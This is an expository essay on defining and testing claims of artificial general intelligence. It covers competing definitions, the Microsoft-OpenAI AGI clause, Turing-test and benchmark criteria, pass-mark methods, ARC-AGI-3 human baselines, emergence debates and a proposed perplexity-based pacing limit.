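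In August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their definition requires full marks on every ability, so one weak ability would disqualify a system. Huxiu reports that Astra invented a shorthand to track the games in ARC-AGI-3, but discarded it afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks. If Astra still cannot store what it learns, it is not AGI by this definition, however good it is at mathematics.

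Of the four definitions, Chollet's gives the strongest case for Astra. According to Huxiu, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. That is evidence of efficient learning, at least within one family of puzzles and with the harness Astra had. A year earlier, people cited this definition, among others, to show how far AI still had to go.

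| Definition | What it counts | Compared with | Level for AGI | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work | Human workers | Better at "most" of it | Undecided: nobody has fixed what "most" means |
| Levels of AGI | Performance across tasks | Skilled adults | 50th percentile on most tasks | Undecided: no fixed set of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | Full marks on all ten | No, if it still cannot store long-term memories |
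| Chollet | Efficiency of learning | People new to the task | None stated | Strong on one family of puzzles |

### Why more evidence may not settle it

Better tests could fill in the "undecided" cells, but the answers might still differ. The researcher Aguilera Briones explains this using "essentially contested concepts", an idea the philosopher W. B. Gallie described in the 1950s. These are terms, such as "democracy", that competent speakers endlessly dispute how to use because the terms praise as well as describe. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, since each values different things in a democracy and neither wants to give up a word that expresses approval.

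"Intelligence" is also a term of praise. In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, their critics largely accepted their account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. The dispute only partly fits Gallie's theory of essentially contested concepts, which also requires the rival parties to recognise a shared example of the concept. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but the parties disagree about which of its features matter.

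*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions of AGI may answer different questions while using the same word. One way to test this is to give each definition its own name. If people spoke of "job-replacing AI", "full-profile AI" and "fast-learning AI", most of the argument about Astra would disappear, because Astra could easily be one of these and not another. People would still disagree over which deserved to be called AGI, and Gallie's theory explains that disagreement. Evidence can settle whether Astra meets a given definition, as the change in its standing under Chollet's shows, but not which definition the term should have.

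Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further, telling Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that mental abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. If she is right, there is no single quantity for a definition of AGI to capture, so anyone defining it has to choose a set of abilities and justify the choice.

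### Replacing the word with a better one

The twentieth-century philosopher Rudolf Carnap called his method for choosing a definition explication. We replace a vague word with a precise one that suits a stated purpose, rather than asking what the vague word really means. For example, we can replace "warm" with temperature. A room can feel warm to one person and cool to another, but both can read 19°C on a thermometer. Carnap judged a replacement by its similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

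Which faults are acceptable in a definition depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones compares four purposes: giving public verdicts on claims, coordinating vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering safety measures. A definition that triggers safety measures should err on the early side and accept some false alarms, but false alarms would be a serious fault in a public verdict. Several precise concepts may therefore need to replace AGI, though precision alone wouldn't justify any of them. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) makes this point about fairness in machine learning, where choosing a metric is part of deciding what the concept of fairness ought to be.

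Researchers are also trying to define the term "AI agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI uses it for systems that carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic uses it for systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Researchers can therefore test very different systems under the same name. To address this, Lassiter and Bent collect measures for five dimensions, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, so that researchers can report how agent-like a system is on each.

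When explication gives an old word like AGI a precise definition, the word keeps its earlier associations. This is mostly not a problem for temperature, but if a company announced AGI under a narrow definition, the public would still take it to mean that a machine now thinks as well as a person. The company can reduce the problem by repeating its definition whenever it makes the claim, but headlines rarely have room for one.

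### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones turns Carnap's method into a procedure called DAF-AGI, for judging definitions of AGI by how well they support public verdicts. It rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether the definition requires breadth that the claimant cannot adjust afterwards
- whether it makes clear if a system must act autonomously
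- whether it specifies the standard or comparison class
- whether its meaning stays stable over time.

The ratings are never added up. A separate governance audit records who wrote the definition, what interests depend on the verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the rules. A financial interest is relevant to whether a definition is fit to be a public standard, but it does not make the definition wrong.

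OpenAI's charter scored partial on all five criteria. *Levels of AGI* scored high on breadth and autonomy and partial on the rest. Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions scored best, with both rated high on testing, breadth and comparison class and partial on the other two. Aguilera Briones then examined a typical claim from the debates of 2023 to 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim passed only under the loosest definition, which lets the claimant choose the tasks. It sounds stronger because it uses the same comparison as a demanding standard like Hendrycks's, a well-educated adult, but it doesn't require systems to match that adult across the whole range of mental tasks.

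The main weakness is that Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring alone. Aguilera Briones admits this and calls the case a plausibility argument, since nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree. At least one rating, the high one for testing given to Hendrycks's definition, is open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the definition as a collection of tasks to assess by hand, which testers may supplement with the best evaluations available at the time. Two careful teams could choose different evaluations and reach different totals, which could justify a "partial" under the framework's own rules. The framework also gives no basis for choosing between Hendrycks's definition and Chollet's, because their ratings are identical, even though Astra may give them different verdicts.

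### Publishing a definition in advance

Perhaps people don't need to agree on what AGI is. A claimant could publish a definition, test a system against it and report the result. People who dislike the definition could still check the claim, and could accept that the system meets the definition while denying that this amounts to AGI. Similarly, a critic of fusion power can accept that a fusion experiment had a gain above one.

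*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attaches numbers to labels such as "Baby AGI", which requires, among other things, that a system's capability in several domains rise at a minimum rate per unit of resource. The rate must be made public before the audit period begins. This stops anyone from changing it after seeing the result, but it gives a skeptic no reason to accept that rate as the threshold for "Baby AGI".

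The developer must also commit to a single definition before the test. So many definitions of AGI have already been published that a developer could otherwise wait for the results and pick one that the system happens to meet. Once the developer has committed, the first standard requires only that the claimant and the people checking use the same definition for that claim.

A definition needs wider agreement when verdicts based on it bind people who did not help choose it, as they would under a law. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that it was "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI.

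### Agreement by vote

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, has asked its panel when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. This gives forecasters an event that will either happen or not, without anyone having to build a test of general intelligence. It also works if specialists recognise AGI before they can define it.

But a majority can vote that AGI exists without sharing a definition of it. Suppose that three of nine panelists use OpenAI's definition, three use Hendrycks's and three use Chollet's, and that a new system meets only OpenAI's and Chollet's. Six of the nine will say that AGI exists, although no more than three support any one definition. The vote could also change while the systems stay the same, if panelists raised or lowered their standards.

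A shared definition helps, but people can still interpret it differently. In surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, experts' median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. A panel's vote is therefore good evidence of what experts are willing to call AGI, but weaker evidence of what a system can do.

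### Agreement by contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

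The charter's definition was too loose for a contract of this size. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had defined AGI financially. OpenAI would reach it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. By Carnap's tests this definition is far more exact than the charter's, and it suits a contract about when investors have earned enough. But it fails badly on similarity, because a popular chatbot funded by advertising might qualify while a highly capable system that nobody wanted to buy would not.

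In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel was an improvement because it separated the party making the claim from the party certifying it. However, the announcement did not list the panel's members or criteria, so outsiders could not have checked its verdict.

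The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 the companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run until 2032. The revenue payments would run until 2030, up to a cap, and would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The public documents do not explain the change, so we cannot infer that the companies thought the panel could not have worked. Two companies can use dates to divide money without defining intelligence, but a government that wants to act when AI reaches some level of capability cannot so easily use a date instead.

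### The case for dropping the term

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as a goal, partly because its vagueness makes bad science worse. If nobody has said what general intelligence is, a researcher can present almost any impressive test as a measure of it, and a critic has trouble showing that the test measures the wrong thing. The paper's table of sample definitions includes one that requires flexibility and reliability comparable to human intelligence and another that requires an AI better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, so a field that aims at both has more than one goal.

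heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April put less emphasis on AGI than OpenAI's 2018 charter did.

Dropping the term "AGI" would not remove the difficulty, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids it and speaks of "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, according to Huxiu. Anyone checking whether such a system had arrived would still have to ask what it must be able to do, how well, and compared with whom. Replacing "AGI" with a list of narrower goals could also neglect the reasonable question behind the term, which is whether one system can handle the variety of things that a person can.

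The advice is easier to follow for individual claims. A developer can leave out "AGI" and say which tasks a system performs, under what conditions, and which people it outperforms. The developer would lose only publicity, and other scientists would have everything they needed to check the claim.

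## Observable criteria and where the line is drawn

A claimant and a skeptic can agree on a definition of AGI and still have no way to test a system against it. For example, the definition "matches a well-educated adult at most mental tasks" leaves the tester to decide which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and what score is good enough. Whoever writes an operational criterion has to settle these choices before the test.

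Researchers have proposed many criteria for machine intelligence. In its review of the claims about Astra, the AGI Society listed a coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and an employment test, in which machines must do the jobs people are paid for. It found no test of AGI that researchers generally accept.

### Defining a concept by its test

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. Einstein had shown that physicists went wrong by talking about distant events happening "at the same time" without asking how anyone would check. Bridgman wanted to prevent such mistakes by tying every concept to a procedure. He accepted the odd consequence that length measured with a rod and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, because the procedures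 differ. The psychologist Edwin Boring had made a similar claim in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test.

The standard objection is that a concept is more than any one test of it. When the Royal Society's committee moved the thermometer from boiling water into steam, it changed the operation. On Bridgman's strict view, it had swapped one concept for another. But the committee thought it had found a better way to fix the same temperature, and "better" is hard to make sense of if the two operations define different concepts. Similarly, if intelligence were just the score on a particular test, a student who stole the answers would become more intelligent, and nobody could criticise the test for measuring intelligence badly.

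Most scientists have kept a weaker version of Bridgman's idea. They treat a test as one of several sources of evidence about a concept, and they distrust claims that can't be tested at all. The criterion for a threshold is therefore a proxy for its definition, and other tests may show that it is a poor one.

### What would count as failure

A criterion must also specify which results would count against the claim. The rule for scoring repeated attempts can by itself determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system books the right flight 60% of the time and gets five independent attempts. If one success is enough, it passes with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If all five must succeed, the probability is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The rule therefore has to be fixed before the results are known, or the claimant can choose whichever figure is more favorable.

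Some criteria can rule out a milestone but can't confirm it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation made clear when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. But it believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. On that view, solving the benchmark is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. ARC Prize doesn't say what score counts as solving the benchmark, but if it is anywhere near 100%, Astra has not met the condition.

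### The Turing test

Turing's imitation game is the most famous operational criterion for machine intelligence. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the game with modern systems in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants were either students or people recruited through a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that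 mostly turns the user's own words into questions.

| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators could not pick out the real person more often than chance, which is 50%. GPT-4.5 passed when it was told to play a character. Without the character, it fooled people 36% of the time, which is below 50% but above the 30% implied by Turing's prediction. Turing offered that figure as a forecast, but people have often used it as a pass mark. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B would both pass without playing a character.

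Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, since the interrogators could only guess, so GPT-4.5 must have matched their idea of a person more closely than the actual people did. The result therefore depends partly on what interrogators in 2025 expected a machine to sound like.

The result persuaded few people that GPT-4.5 was intelligent in the way humans are. Five minutes of small talk covers little of what people can do, and Jones and Bergen treated the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems, leaving open what it shows about intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block had raised a deeper objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next line, which would pass the test even though almost nobody would call it intelligent.

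A longer test would answer the complaint about small talk. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours with each candidate, and the machine has to convince at least two of them. Block's objection would still apply, because it concerns the definition, and a stricter test would still measure only conversation.

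### Four tests for one system

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. Its question requires a single system to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd problems, which ask what a word such as "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence
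- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The most important requirement is that a single system perform all the tasks. Without it, a developer could meet the criteria by putting a chatbot, a mathematics program and a game-playing program behind one menu. Metaculus rules this out by requiring, for example, that the system be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game.

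Everything here is observable, but some of the criteria no longer work well. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019. A developer that trains on much of the public web may be unable to show that its data contained fewer than ten SAT papers, however good its model is at mathematics. The game was a sensible choice when learning programs played it very badly. Uber's researchers later beat it with Go-Explore, but that took billions of frames, and the 100 hours allowed is only about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. Because the question requires all four tests, the date on which "weakly general AI" arrives could depend on whether anyone tests a system on a forty-year-old game under the right conditions.

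### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a looser rule. They bet, at odds of 10 to 1, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

Two of the tasks are to understand a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about the characters' motives. Others are to write short biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts or cases, to learn almost any new video game within hours, to write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and to convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.

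Marcus and Brundage specified that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to the AGI Society. Fewer than eight would be much weaker evidence against it. A system with the abilities of an average person would fail all three prize-level tasks, so it could complete seven at most and would fall short of eight. Several readers of their post complained that these tasks test for something closer to superintelligence.

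Another reader noticed that the bet didn't make clear whether a system had to repeat its success, which matters because "You can always get a single fluke". One legal brief without an invented case doesn't show that a system can write such briefs reliably. A third pointed out that 10,000 lines of code could be a simple website or the core of an operating system. Judges have to resolve such problems, and Marcus told readers that he and Brundage had given the judges broad discretion. That discretion lets them handle awkward cases sensibly, such as a film with a deliberately ambiguous ending, but makes the verdict harder to predict from the text of the bet.

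### All, most or average

Metaculus uses an all-of rule, under which a system has to pass every test. The bet uses a *k*-of-*n* rule, with *k* = 8 and *n* = 10. A third option is to average the scores and compare the average with a pass mark. Here are three invented systems that each take four tests:

| System | Scores | At least 70 on all four | At least 70 on three of four | Average of at least 75 |
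|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 90, 85, 40 | Fail | Pass | Pass (77.5) |
| B | 74, 72, 71, 70 | Pass | Pass | Fail (71.8) |
| C | 100, 100, 65, 60 | Fail | Fail | Pass (81.3) |

Only System B passes the rule that looks strictest, yet it alone fails the rule based on the average. B suits someone who wants a system without serious gaps, but someone who can have a person handle the weak areas might prefer A or C.

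A rule that requires a system to pass every test becomes harder to satisfy with each added test. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 60% of the time, but it passes at least eight 99% of the time. An eight-of-ten rule is therefore much less sensitive to one chance failure or one faulty test. However, it lets systems with quite different abilities qualify, since two systems could each pass eight tests and have only six in common.

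The rule for reaching a threshold can also differ from what the quoted number suggests. Hendrycks's threshold requires full marks, so a system must meet every criterion, even though the total out of 100 looks like an average.

Many examinations combine rules. In the British driving test, for example, a candidate may make up to 15 minor faults but no serious or dangerous one. A similar standard would suit a claim about AI that does legal work, and might allow a few clumsy paragraphs but no invented cases.

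### Setting a pass mark

Examiners have been choosing pass marks for a long time, and many professional examinations use a method that William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone who is only just good enough to qualify. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. A judge's estimates add up to the score that he or she expects from the borderline candidate, and the pass mark is the average over the judges:

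pass mark = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₘ) / *m*

where *T*₁ is the first judge's total and *m* is the number of judges.

On a test of five questions, the first judge might estimate 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If two other judges' totals are 3.15 and 3.75, the pass mark is the average, 10.4 / 3 ≈ 3.47, or 69%, and a candidate needs four correct answers. The judges don't agree very well, since on a paper of 100 similar questions one would set the pass mark at 63 and another at 75. Panels usually discuss such differences, look at how real candidates did and then estimate again.

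The method works because the judges know borderline candidates. A senior nurse has met many new nurses who were barely ready, but nobody has met a borderline AGI. A panel could instead imagine a borderline person, such as an adult who only just counts as well educated, but the resulting pass mark would mean something different for a machine. An examiner can assume that a person who answers the hard questions correctly also knows much of the easier material the exam left out. AI systems often fail at things that people find easy, so the same score is weaker evidence of what else they can do.

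A pass mark also reflects how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a false "yes" does harm *A* and a false "no" does harm *B*, the sensible rule is to say "yes" only when the probability that the system has the capability is above

*A* / (*A* + *B*)

If a false "yes" is nine times as harmful as a false "no", the claimant should be at least 90% sure before saying "yes". That standard might suit an announcement that AGI has arrived. If a false "no" is nine times as harmful, 10% is enough. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards against a dangerous ability is roughly in this position. Two careful people can therefore apply different pass marks to the same results without either being wrong about the system.

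### Which humans?

Setting a "human level" pass mark by measuring people still requires choices about whom to test and how to combine their results. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. It reports that people can solve 100% of the environments (its term for the games), but that doesn't mean each person solved all of them.

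The benchmark rewards systems for using few actions, so it also needs a human figure for efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. People who gave up don't affect this median, although they do affect how well the average person did. Imagine that five people try a level. Three finish, in 20, 30 and 40 actions, and two give up. The baseline is 30. Under a simplified scoring rule that divides the baseline by the player's actions, caps the result at 1 and gives 0 for an unfinished level, the five score

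(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.55

The average player scores 55% on a scale where 100% is supposed to be human performance.

The real figures show a similar gap. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to want a lower human figure, because it was arguing that the standard harness understated its models' ability. But we should expect this gap when a baseline leaves out the people who gave up.

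Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is thus above the average tester and well below the human baseline, though the two figures may come from different sets of games. With OpenAI's own settings, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human parity by this measure. But the baseline depends on how people were tested. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, regardless of how many actions they took. People trying to use fewer actions might have set a harder baseline.

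A claim of human-level performance should specify the group (everyone who tried, those who finished, or experts), the statistic (average, median or best) and what the participants had an incentive to achieve. For ARC-AGI-3, "human level" ranges from about 48% to 100% depending on these choices.

### Does a threshold need a natural break?

Some thresholds mark a natural break, such as the boiling point of water, while others divide a continuous range, such as the pass mark of 43 correct answers on a driving theory test. Both kinds are useful. When there is a natural break, the exact position of the line hardly matters, as with Soter's threshold for planets. Without one, a small change in the pass mark changes some results, and people who fail by a point will dispute it.

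Some AI abilities at first seemed to have natural thresholds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then accuracy rose sharply. Wei's team found dozens of such cases.

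Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump can come from the way researchers score the answers. Consider a task of ten steps, where a model succeeds only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, success on the whole task is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each step | Success over ten steps |
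|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that improves steadily on each step seems useless for a long time and then suddenly competent. Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, and the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. They then produced apparent emergence in image-recognition systems by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

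This undermines the idea that something inside the model must have changed abruptly, but the all-or-nothing score is still valid. Someone who asks a system to transfer money in ten steps has no use for nine correct ones, so the difference between a 0.35 and a 0.90 chance of success matters to them. But the jump is a property of the model and task together, because its position depends on the length of the task. Over 100 steps, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 gives only a 0.37 chance of success, and a model needs 0.999 to reach 0.90.

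Later work revived part of the original idea. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, then improved. The same pattern appeared with scores that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) showed that some jumps are at least partly predictable. Giving small models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier, and the results were used to estimate when larger models would acquire it without that training.

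Whether the pace of progress appears to change also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. But a single straight line fit an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

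### Astra's jump

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The change looks abrupt on ARC Prize's own benchmark. OpenAI reported that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, and GPT-5.5 before it 0.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30% in July, so the jump was smaller for the field as a whole. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, showed no comparable leap. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14.

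One reason is that a leap on one benchmark moves a combined index only a little. Another is the shape of the curve. Epoch's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steep the curve is. When *C* is far below *D*, progress barely shows. In the middle of the curve, the same amount of progress moves the score by tens of points.

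We can undo the curve by converting each score *s* into odds, *s* / (1 − *s*), because equal steps in *C* multiply the odds by equal amounts. The odds are about 0.004 for GPT-5.5, 0.085 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.68 for Astra, so they rose by a factor of 21 and then by a factor of 20. On this scale, Astra's gain over Sol was about the same as Sol's gain over GPT-5.5, although the raw scores rose by 55 points and 7 points respectively. Three results are too few to establish a trend, an efficiency score is not quite a success rate, and the calculation assumes that the harness stayed the same. Still, a jump from 8% to 63% is compatible with steady progress in *C*.

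### Limits by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on any set of tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also argued that developers should agree on shared limits that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

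log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. With three tokens and probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the log-perplexity is about 0.77 and the perplexity about 2.15. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, and they measure it on text that the model has not seen in training. They do so after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions.

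Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the figures OpenAI linked to particular abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI saw what it called transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. The Vanguard USA notes that the test text came from OpenAI's internal code.

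Those levels are descriptions after the fact, and Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level. The measure can therefore show that a model has moved into unfamiliar territory, which is a reason for caution, but it can't yet be used to predict whether a model at 0.69 will have a particular ability.

He also named four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes at length. Developers use different test data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses progress made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible value, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. What a limit would mean depends on that floor. A model that goes from 0.70 to 0.68 has removed 40% of the reducible error if the floor is 0.65, but 7% if it is 0.40.

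Microsoft soon showed that companies can compare their results. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The figures were directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. If they didn't, the difference in tokens would change the result. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one cuts it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. Suleyman suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, which is the same for every model.

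The figures also show an abrupt change in pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, but doubts this.

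Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His most telling evidence came from OpenAI's models. He compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, in figures that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces:

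| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost identical perplexity but are 22 points apart on the index, because OpenAI improved o1 and o3 with a later stage of training. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A limit meant to keep capabilities below some level requires an upper bound.

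A perplexity limit also reverses developers' usual incentive to look good on a test, because they would want their models to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether it was a trick. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. They still favour the proposal, because it would provide more time and because developers could amend a standard once they had one.

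The proposal uses perplexity as its measure, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki has given neither a first limit nor a date. He did say that the standard should specify what developers must achieve before going past a limit, and suggested that one requirement could be a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would need to make that requirement as observable as the perplexity figure. Otherwise, they could know exactly when they had reached the limit and still argue about whether they were allowed to pass it.

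## What a benchmark score supports

Even with a clear criterion and a pass mark fixed in advance, a claimant needs evidence that the system meets them, and in AI that evidence is usually a benchmark score. Suppose a model passes 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, and its developer announces that AI can now do the job of a professional software engineer. The announcement depends on six premises:

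1. The model passed 80.3% of the tasks.
2. The tasks are sound, so that correct work passes and incorrect work fails.
3. The model had not seen the tasks or their solutions in training.
4. The tasks measure skill at software engineering and not something else.
5. That skill carries over to the work that engineers are paid for.
6. A score of 80.3% is above a pass mark that someone has justified.

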